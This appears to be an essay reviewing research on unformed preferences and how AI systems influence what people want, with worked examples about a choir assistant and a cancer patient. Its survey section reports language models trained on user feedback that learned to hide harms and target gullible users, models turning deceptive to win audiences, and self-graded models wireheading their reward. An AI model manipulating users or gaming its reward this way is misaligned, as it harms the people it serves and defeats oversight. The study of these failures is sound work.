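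An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the weakness of initial reward. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry. When he comes to hate the life, it will keep encouraging him, because only his old ambition counts. The natural-shifts rule has the same result, since without the AI he would have kept the ambition and never acted on it.

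Changing how far ahead an AI plans doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because it gets a click now and loses trust only later. An AI that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait but will convert Bob, because the benefit of converting him comes only later.

The paper compares recommender systems trained for long-term engagement to real-time reward. It compares RLHF, in its usual form, to final reward, since people rate an answer after reading it and the answer may have flattered or misled them.

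ParetoUD, the most cautious rule, would forbid even the neutral question about the choir. The man could come to prefer staying out, and by that preference a 60 percent chance of joining is worth 0.6 × (−5) = −3, which is worse than doing nothing. The assistant would therefore have to keep quiet about the choir, even though the man could always refuse.

Doing nothing is also a strange baseline when a value is still unformed. If nobody mentions the choir, the man may never form a view about it, leaving no natural preference against which to judge the assistant's influence. Rules that depend on what would have happened without the AI therefore need a different baseline, such as a conversation with a friend.

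Kanwal and Tran also criticize ParetoUD for recommending inaction so often. They propose an influence budget, which limits how far the AI may move a person's preferences from where a reference policy would have taken them, both in total and at each step. The reference could vary with the setting. A teaching assistant, for example, might have to match a human tutor. They don't settle which reference to use or how large the budget should be, and they acknowledge that using no intervention as the reference works badly for someone whose current path includes addiction.

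### Penalizing shifts in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tried something like this on simulated users. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users with tastes in some directions chose more predictably and were easier to please. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards one of those directions.

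They then trained another recommender on the sum of three scores. The first was ordinary engagement. The second measured how well the recommended items suited the user's original tastes, and the third measured how well they suited the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations.

| Score | Trained on engagement alone | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.28 |
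| Fit with original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Fit with tastes after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Engagement fell by 30 percent, and users' tastes stayed much closer to the two references. The improvement in the last two scores isn't surprising, since the second recommender had trained on them.

A real service can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. When they used this model both to train and to score the recommenders, it correctly ranked the penalized one higher. But it gave the unpenalized recommender a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could identify the worse system and still underestimate how bad it was.

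The simulated users always had definite tastes because the researchers programmed them in. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes such preferences exist. They also chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often real recommenders manipulate people. If a listener had no taste in music yet, random playlists would help form one, and the penalty would then keep the listener close to whatever taste those playlists produced.

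### Removing the reward for influence

A penalty discourages any departure from the reference, whatever caused it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose instead that the AI gain nothing by influencing people's preferences. They call something *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and suggest political beliefs as a possible example. A *path-specific objective* rewards an AI only for effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

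In the simplest example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the robot calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because the objective removes only the reason to push.

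Scoring the choir assistant by the neutral question works similarly, with the man's wish as the delicate part. The designer must supply a default here too. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that designers could predict how the delicate part would develop under a policy they trust, apply a simple rule for how it usually develops, or hold it at its present state. They show that earlier proposals, including the one by Armstrong and colleagues, can be seen as special cases of this approach.

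They also point out that experiments generally can't measure these path-specific effects once an AI acts over more than one step. The choir shows why. By asking the two questions of two large groups, a designer could learn that 60 percent say yes to one and 90 percent to the other, but not how many individuals would have switched. The leading question scores 1.5 if it only turns refusals into agreement. If it also puts off 10 percent of people who would have agreed to the neutral question, it must have turned 40 percent the other way, and its score is

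0.5 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 0.5

The neutral question wins in either case, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Drift that no reward explains

An AI can change people's preferences even if it gains nothing by doing so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became slightly more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the recommender's incentive to change users' preferences reduced the change without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random.

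This comparison separates *steering*, the part of the change that disappears when the system is no longer rewarded for influencing people, from *drift*, a side effect of what the system does for other reasons. Here an accurate recommender caused more drift than a random one because it showed people the same topics more often. Another method repeatedly moved recommenders between groups of users. This slowed the change at first but eventually increased it, partly because it made the recommendations more accurate.

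Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence does it little harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also describe a case where this fails because the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalize them. An unformed value seems especially unlikely to be stable, because a careless first question could settle it.

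*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) extends the idea of drift to chatbots. It defines drift as a gradual, often unnoticed move away from a baseline to a state that wouldn't typically arise otherwise. Someone might start by using a chatbot to explore political arguments and end up sharing its claims without checking them.

The choir assistant could drift too, saying "You've always loved singing in the car" only because it had learned to write warmly and encouragingly. To test this, its designers could train a second version that isn't rewarded when the user says yes. If that version asks fewer leading questions, the reward was producing some of them. If it doesn't, changing the reward further won't help, and the designers will have to change how the assistant writes.

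### What tests on language models have added

Most of these proposals for preventing steering date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers tested them only in toy worlds and on simulated recommenders, if at all. Researchers have since found similar incentives in language models, but they have demonstrated the problem more often than they have tested these remedies.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some of these users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave the model better ratings. The model learned to leave out the bad consequences, and far more users went ahead.

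These undecided users are the closest match to people with unformed values, but Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so pleasantly. In another test, only 2 percent of users were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background details and give them that encouragement, while treating everyone else properly. Filtering out bad conversations with another model during training helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

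Such targeting would be hard to detect by comparing group averages. If a leading question changed the answers of only 2 percent of people, the share saying yes would rise by at most 2 percentage points. If about half of people said yes to begin with, detecting that rise would take around 10,000 people in each group, by the usual rule of thumb. An auditor would do better to look separately at users who seem easily led.

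El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found that models trained to win over simulated audiences became more deceptive, even when told to stay truthful. In one setting, sales rose 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing rose 14 percent. This is evidence that models will deceive an audience to win its approval, but it doesn't show that they change what the audience wants, since a customer who believes a false claim about a product may still want the same things as before.

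*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests steering more cleanly. *Wireheading* means raising the reward signal itself instead of doing the task. Models graded their own answers in every condition, but the grade determined the reward in only one. In that condition, reward rose faster than accuracy and often reached its maximum. The conditions differed only in whether the grade determined the reward, so that link accounts for the difference in results. The same design could test whether an AI asks leading questions, using a person's yes instead of the model's grade.

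*MONA* (2025), a newer remedy, trains an AI to maximize only the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgment of how much that action will help later. The AI can still take useful early steps, because the overseer approves of them, but it isn't rewarded for a long scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. This would remove the reward for slowly reshaping a user's tastes over many conversations, unless the overseer approved of each step. It helps less in the choir example, where the leading question gets a yes immediately.

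*Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that existing reinforcement learning for language models considers people's immediate preferences and doesn't penalize their deterioration over time. It proposes collecting preferences over longer periods and using the results in training as limits or rewards, which would apply something like the recommender penalty to chatbots.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and behavior change. An elicitor needs both measures because people may change their minds after an honest conversation, and a manipulative one may have no effect. Neither measure shows whether the model's training rewarded the change, so distinguishing steering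 from drift still requires a second model trained without that reward.

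## Helping a person form a value, and judging how it was done

After checking for hidden wishes, careless answers and inexperience, the doctor may conclude that the cancer patient has no view yet on the two drugs. Asking again in the same way won't produce a truer answer. The doctor can leave the matter open for a while, help the patient form a view, or follow a rule agreed on for such cases. An AI that advises patients has the same options, and it can't justify any of them by pointing to a wish the patient already had.

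### Leaving the matter open

Waiting makes sense when the decision isn't urgent and the options will still exist later. Kanwal and Tran make this part of *constructive alignment*, their 2026 proposal for governing how an AI influences people's preferences over time. One of its conditions, *empowerment under uncertainty*, applies when a person's wishes are unclear, conflicting or changeable. The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should favor actions that preserve the person's ability to shape their own future.

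Researchers usually measure empowerment by how strongly a person's actions influence the situations they can reach later. If the patient can start on either drug and switch after two weeks, a later decision will still make a large difference, but it would change nothing if the first dose of one drug ruled out the other. Kanwal and Tran add that keeping the options available isn't enough, because what happens in the meantime also affects beliefs and preferences. A patient who may switch at any time, but hears only about the benefits of the current drug, may never seriously consider switching.

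Waiting also has drawbacks, since the tumor may grow and the patient will get the hospital's default treatment until they decide. The doctor therefore needs a good reason for that default and a date for returning to the question. It also helps to write down that the patient is undecided, because if the form has boxes only for the two drugs, the next doctor will take a tick in either box for a preference.

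### Architects instead of archaeologists

When waiting isn't possible or doesn't help, the elicitor can build a preference with the person. In 1993 Gregory and colleagues proposed this for environmental surveys. They wanted survey designers to work like architects, who build "a defensible expression of value", rather than like archaeologists, who carefully uncover what is already there.

One of their reasons was a 1979 experiment in which people judged how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society. One group compared each death with a loss of $1 million, and another with a loss of $10,000. People answered with a multiple, such as twice or half as serious. The two groups gave almost the same multiples. For a death caused by alcohol, the average was 0.91 in the first group and 0.89 in the second. Taken literally, the first group valued such a death at $910,000 and the second at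 $8,900.

Gregory and colleagues allow for other explanations, but they think these people had a reliable sense of which deaths were worse and no dollar figure in mind for any of them. An archaeologist would keep digging for the figure. Gregory and colleagues would have the elicitor construct it in steps that other people can inspect. They illustrate the steps with a company that spills a pollutant into Lake Michigan:

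1. Analysts list everything about the spill that matters to people. Experts describe the physical damage, and three to ten small groups with different interests, such as environmentalists and local businesses, explain which effects they care about. Dead fish might matter because they spoil beaches, reduce genetic diversity and cost fishing jobs.
2. The groups score each effect on a fixed scale. For example, 0 could stand for no dead fish per acre of beach and 100 for the largest number that might reasonably occur. They then give each scale a weight, which expresses how much it counts compared with the others.
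3. Analysts combine the scores and weights into a total. All the effects now have the same unit, so in theory the analysts can convert the total into dollars if they know the price of just one effect, such as the loss of a ton of fish to a fishery.
4. Analysts vary the scores and weights to see how much the total depends on them.

The second step includes many checks. For example, if a group thinks scale A matters twice as much as B, and B four times as much as C, the analyst asks whether A matters eight times as much as C.

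This method lets residents express what they care about without having to understand the lake's chemistry. It also avoids asking them to pay for damage that someone else caused. In one survey that Gregory and colleagues cite, 35 percent of people refused to name a price for cleaner air or said they would pay nothing, although they valued it highly on other scales. Some of them may have firmly believed that the polluter should pay.

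This depth limits participation to fewer than 100 people, compared with hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey. If the groups reach different totals at the end, the analyst may also explore whether small changes in their weights would be acceptable and bring the totals closer. People who have not yet formed their weights may accept small changes in whichever direction the analyst suggests, and the analyst will then have produced much of the agreement. Publishing the original weights next to the revised ones would be safer.

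### A building code

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) proposes a code for elicitors, like the building codes architects have to follow. It describes faults that can occur while a person constructs a preference, and offers guidelines for reducing them. One fault is starting from the wrong problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) quote the 1999 paper's warning that people may work with objectives that wouldn't be "most critical to them upon reflection". For example, a patient who compares drugs only on months and nausea may forget that one requires a weekly trip to a distant hospital.

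The experiments on prices, anchors and choices revealed many other faults. A code for the cancer patient that guards against them could look like this:

| Step | Possible fault | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Settle the purpose | The method suits a forecast, but the patient needs help with a decision | Write down what the answer is for |
| 2. List what matters | The patient overlooks something important | Ask for the patient's own list first, then show concerns that other patients have raised |
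| 3. Explain the options | The first topic gets too much weight | Give each concern similar space, and go through them again in another order |
| 4. Weigh the concerns | A question about months draws attention to length of life, and a direct choice lets the patient avoid the trade-off | Ask in both ways and discuss any conflict |
| 5. State a preference | A number on the form acts as an anchor | Leave out example figures |
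| 6. Test the result | Giving reasons makes the patient more attached to an answer | Keep the first answer, and ask again on another day without reading it back |

The first step matters because Payne and colleagues hold that the code must suit the purpose of the valuation, which may be design or prediction. A pollster predicting a referendum on cleaning up the lake should include whatever will sway voters, including anger at the company. A court setting damages may need to exclude that anger, because blame is irrelevant to the size of the loss under the American law that Gregory and colleagues discuss. Similarly, a code that helps an AI accurately predict what tired patients say in a ten-minute appointment may be the wrong one for helping them decide.

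Two careful doctors could both follow all six steps and leave the same patient with different preferences, just as a building code rules out unsafe houses but still allows many different ones. Slovic accepts this and considers quite different justifications equally legitimate if people derived them thoughtfully.

### Finding where the treatment decision turns

The weights in the second of Gregory and colleagues' steps may be exactly what a patient lacks. A small calculation shows when this matters. Let treatment A be the stronger drug and treatment B the milder one, and say that the doctor and patient have scored both from 0 to 1:

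| | Length of life | Freedom from side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Treatment B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If *w* is the weight on length of life and 1 − *w* the weight on freedom from side effects, the totals are

A = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

B = 0.5w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.3w

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.62. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. The totals are equal when 0.9*w* = 0.5, which makes *w* about 0.56. A conversation that moved the patient's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore change the treatment.

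If the doctor records only that the patient prefers A, nobody can tell how close the decision was. The doctor should look for the range of weights the patient finds acceptable and report whether it includes 0.56.

| Acceptable weights on length of life | Better treatment | What the doctor should report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.75 | A throughout | The patient prefers A, although the exact weight is unsettled |
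| 0.30 to 0.50 | B throughout | The patient prefers B, although the exact weight is unsettled |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | A or B, depending on the weight | The patient has no settled preference between A and B |

So a patient can have a preference without having formed an exact weight. In the first two rows, asking more about that weight would tire the patient without changing the treatment.

The scores can also be wrong. If A's score for freedom from side effects should be 0.4, the turning point falls to 0.50, and if it should be 0.2, the turning point rises to 0.60. Two weeks on the stronger drug might settle this, because the patient can discover how badly they tolerate it.

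A weight also has no meaning until the scales are fixed. The stronger drug gives eighteen months on average and the milder one twelve. If every month counts equally, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 imply a scale from 4.5 to 19.5 months. Now suppose the doctor uses a scale from 0 to 30 months instead. The scores for length of life become 0.6 and 0.4, and a patient who still answers "60 percent for length of life" gets

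A = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

B = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56

Treatment B now scores higher, although neither the drugs nor the patient's answer has changed. This is why Gregory and colleagues insist that analysts specify the range of each scale carefully and then keep it. The doctor should ask whether the relief from side effects that the milder drug offers would be worth giving up six months of life, which is the trade-off at the turning point, rather than how important length of life is in general.

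With only two concerns, the arithmetic adds little to that question. It helps more with five or six, because people who face a complicated choice tend to simplify it and use less of the information than they think. The formula also assumes that the value of one thing doesn't depend on how much there is of another. A patient who says that extra months count only if they can enjoy them rejects this assumption, so the doctor needs a different formula. Gregory and colleagues note that such an answer may indicate another value that nobody has listed yet.

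### Letting an AI conduct the interview

Long conversations of this kind are expensive, so researchers have tried having language models conduct them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation and a test of it with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl thinking about an abortion.

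A second chatbot, based on GPT-4, then interviewed them. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about an important choice in their own life, or about somebody they admired and what that person would pay attention to when choosing. It used the answers to write a *values card*, a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Someone who valued honesty, for example, might pay attention to how others could misread their words.

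Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, about fictional people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers linked the two values. The resulting map, the *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 links.

The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97 percent ended up with a card. Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their value's position in the graph was fair. Participants also said they had a clearer idea of what mattered to them than when they started.

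That last result could mean that the interview uncovered a value or helped to form one. The fact that people feel represented by a card is not strong evidence that it captures what they value, since participants in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended answers they had never given. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people who began with ideological statements felt as well represented as everyone else, and take this as a sign that slogans don't distort the method. But the result would be the same if a well-written card pleased almost everybody. To test this, researchers could show some participants a card from a stranger's interview and ask whether it expressed what they cared about.

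The stories raise a similar problem, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could test this by giving half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. If most people in each group approved of the move they read about, the links would reflect good storytelling more than shared judgments of wisdom.

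Reflective Verbal Reward Design, the 2025 project on eliciting values through dialogue, took a more individual approach. A language model discussed examples of an AI's behavior with each of 30 people, and a second model used each conversation to predict that person's judgments of new examples. Its predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a version without the reflective dialogue. This is useful for building an AI that acts on people's considered views. But some participants may have formed those views during the dialogue, so the accuracy doesn't show that they held them beforehand.

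### Whether the person would have endorsed the opposite

An interviewer who helps a person form a value needs a way to judge whether the value belongs to that person. A natural test is to ask the person later whether they are glad of the result. Kanwal and Tran include this test in their proposal as *reflective endorsement*. They judge a whole course of events by the preferences the person has at the end, and allow only limited regret. They note that the verdict depends on when someone asks.

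The same process may have produced both the value and the person's approval of it. Slovic suggests that patients and physicians work out a strong rationale for the treatment, partly because this might protect the patient from regret. This advice is kind, but following it makes a lack of regret weaker evidence that the patient chose well.

A better test would find out whether people would have endorsed the opposite value too. Researchers could do this for a low-stakes decision, such as which instrument to learn. They would take people with no settled preference, assign half of them at random to a conversation that favors the piano and half to one that favors the violin, and return a year later. The figures in this table are invented:

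| Glad after the piano conversation | Glad after the violin conversation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Approval follows the conversation and gives no reason to prefer either instrument |
| 90% | 30% | Something about these people suits the piano better |
| 40% | 40% | Neither conversation led to a choice that most people could live with |

The teachers in the first row may have done nothing wrong. A person can become a happy pianist or a happy violinist, and either love may be real. But a teacher who steered every student to the piano couldn't defend this by citing the students' gratitude, because they would have been just as grateful for the violin.

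Nobody should run this experiment on cancer patients. But a doctor can ask a patient to imagine having chosen the other drug, and to explain how they might have come to be content with it. If the patient can do this easily, they may be less settled than they feel. If they can't, they may have a firm value or just a good rationale for their choice.

### Openness and the chance to turn back

Other tests apply to the conversation instead of its result. One is whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. The assistant that was trying to get the retired man to join a choir could have told him, "I'm mentioning your singing because that makes people say yes more often." If the assistant can succeed only by hiding this, the man has good reason to distrust the answer it got from him.

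Being open about an influence isn't enough to make it harmless, as the poetry experiment and the warnings about a biased writing assistant showed. But a person who knows about it can at least object, ask for another wording, or bring in somebody else.

How a value was formed matters for consent. MacLean, in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2006), points out that we rely on consent to distinguish life-saving surgery from an assault with a deadly weapon. He adds that democratic governments regulate when unequal power or new technology threatens to make consent ineffective. We can't rely on a patient's consent that much if the doctor or the AI largely produced it without the patient's knowledge. The patient could instead consent to the process, by agreeing at the start that the doctor will help them form a view and by learning how the doctor intends to do it.

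Some writers doubt that ordinary consent works even then. *Uncharted Terrain* (2014), an article on end-of-life care, argues that shared decision-making assumes a capacity for rational choice that dying patients don't always have. *Forced to be free?* (Levy, 2012) argues that restricting informed consent can increase patients' autonomy, because biases make it harder for them to pursue their most important goals. This is plausible for a patient who wants above all to be at a daughter's wedding but misunderstands the survival figures. It is less plausible when the patient has no settled goal, because a doctor who restricted the choice between the two drugs would then be deciding how many months of life a clear head is worth.

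Another test is whether the person can undo the change. The patient might be able to stop taking a drug but not go back to what they preferred before starting it. Simon and colleagues raise the related worry that if people kept every preference they constructed, one decision could constrain many later ones that involve the same considerations, and it isn't clear that this would be desirable. A patient who came to prioritize length of life while choosing a drug might find it harder to choose comfort a year later.

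The doctor can check for this by having a colleague argue for the other drug a week later. A patient who listens and keeps their choice has passed a harder test than one who has heard only one side. But reversibility can't be a strict requirement. Nobody can unlearn how to read, and we don't think teachers wrong people by teaching them. Reversibility matters most when the influence served someone else's interests or when the person had little say in it.

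Nora Ammann, an AI safety researcher who wrote about "the value change problem" in 2023, argues that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines it themselves, which depends on how much they can affect the process while it is happening. A patient who can interrupt, ask for a different question or end the conversation has more control than one who reads messages that an AI has tailored to them. However, self-determination comes in degrees, and people exercise it using the values that the process may be changing.

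Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think an AI would need to know people's reasons to tell such cases apart. Someone may put their career before their relationships out of ambition or under social pressure, and a plain ranking looks the same in both cases. Edelman and colleagues want models of value with enough structure to distinguish drift or manipulation from a change that comes from reconsidering what matters and that the person would endorse on reflection. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical.

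### Five conditions and a leading question

Each of these tests can fail by itself, so it makes sense to combine several, as constructive alignment does. Kanwal and Tran accept that an AI will influence people's preferences whatever it does, and propose five conditions on how it may do so. The leading question about the choir shows how much these conditions would catch. Suppose the retired man really does sing in the car and enjoys the choir after joining.

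| Condition | What it requires | Result for the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI doesn't set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against each other | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | The person doesn't regret the outcome later | Passes |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where a reference policy would have taken them | Depends on the measure |
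| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The AI keeps options open while the person's wishes are unclear | Passes if he can easily leave, though a trial evening would be better |

The conditions would be stricter in Bob's case, where he came to believe conspiracy theories. He may be glad of his new beliefs, but they are false, so the AI violated epistemic integrity. The leading question can work without any falsehood, so bounded influence is the only condition it is likely to violate.

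Whether it does depends on how designers measure the influence. If they measure how much the man's tastes shifted, the change may be tiny. In the treatment example, moving one weight from 0.5 to 0.6 was enough to change the choice of drug. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead compare the choices people would make. That comparison would clearly show the effect of the leading question, which made many more people say yes. Comparing choices is safer for unformed values, since a small push can determine what a person chooses.

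Kanwal and Tran call their conditions one possible set and don't specify how much regret to tolerate. They also suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence. A program that recommends one film needs less supervision than an assistant that talks to the same person every day for years.

### Asking what a wiser self would want

The tests so far assess a conversation by the views the person actually holds later. Another approach is to ask what the person would want under better conditions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this for all of humanity, called *coherent extrapolated volition*. In his proposal, as Klingefjord and colleagues quote it, an AI should work out what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

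This has a clear advantage over acting on whatever people say today, because it would correct the smoker who thinks smoking is harmless and could reveal conclusions people haven't yet drawn from their own values. Yudkowsky limited the proposal to wishes on which the extrapolation converges. If some careful ways of extending the cancer patient's thinking led to the stronger drug and others to the milder one, an AI that applied the same rule to one person would have no extrapolated wish to act on. It would have to leave the matter open or find another basis for acting.

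In his 2021 essay "On the limits of idealized values", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. He had found this view attractive but came to see problems with it. One is circularity, because deciding what would improve a person already requires values. Someone who wishes to be more disciplined and someone who wishes to be more spontaneous would idealize themselves differently. Another is indeterminacy, because there are many ways to idealize a person and they may lead to different values.

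Carlsmith calls the third problem passivity. A person who always tries to match the self they would become is waiting for an answer from a hypothetical self, which has no authority unless they decide to grant it. He concludes that people have to create themselves to some extent, often here and now. This fits the unformed case. The patient can use an imagined wiser self as an adviser, for example by asking which choice they would respect in ten years, but they still have to choose.

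Klingefjord and colleagues object on more practical grounds that it is unclear how an AI would carry out the extrapolation, and that nobody could easily inspect the result. They prefer a record of explicit values that people can read and correct. Neither the patient nor the doctor could check an AI's claim about what the patient's wiser self wanted if the AI simply announced it. If the AI also gave the facts and reasons behind the claim, the patient could consider them and perhaps come to agree.

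### Acting on agreed norms

Sometimes a decision has to be made before the person can form a view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a basis for acting that doesn't require a complete set of preferences. They argue that an AI should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the matter. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, much as we expect a pharmacist to be a good pharmacist to every customer. Learning a reward function from people would still suit narrow tasks, where they are willing to trade their values against each other on one scale.

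Norms can settle a question even when nobody had a prior preference. Few people have an innate preference for driving on one side of the road, but once a country has agreed to drive on the right, everyone has a good reason to do so. Patients, doctors and families could similarly agree on what an AI should do when a patient has no view. They might require it to cover survival and daily life in equal depth, to get the patient's first answer before showing any prediction, and to bring in a human when the patient's weights fall on both sides of the turning point. They might also agree on a default treatment for emergencies.

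The main danger is that a default will override a value the patient does have. A rule that suits most undecided patients could be terrible for someone with a firm wish that nobody has asked about, so the checks for hidden and undiscovered preferences have to come first. Agreement can be unfair too. If a company writes the norms for its own assistant, they may favor the company, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant parties to negotiate them. The negotiators may also have unformed views, and then whoever drafts the first proposal could strongly influence the rule.

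Even so, a public rule has an advantage over a private guess about what someone wants. If retired people, their families and the choir had agreed beforehand on the reference question for scoring the choir assistant, the company couldn't pick one that made its product look good. The man could also find out who chose the question and argue for a different one, though the agreement wouldn't show what he had wanted all along.
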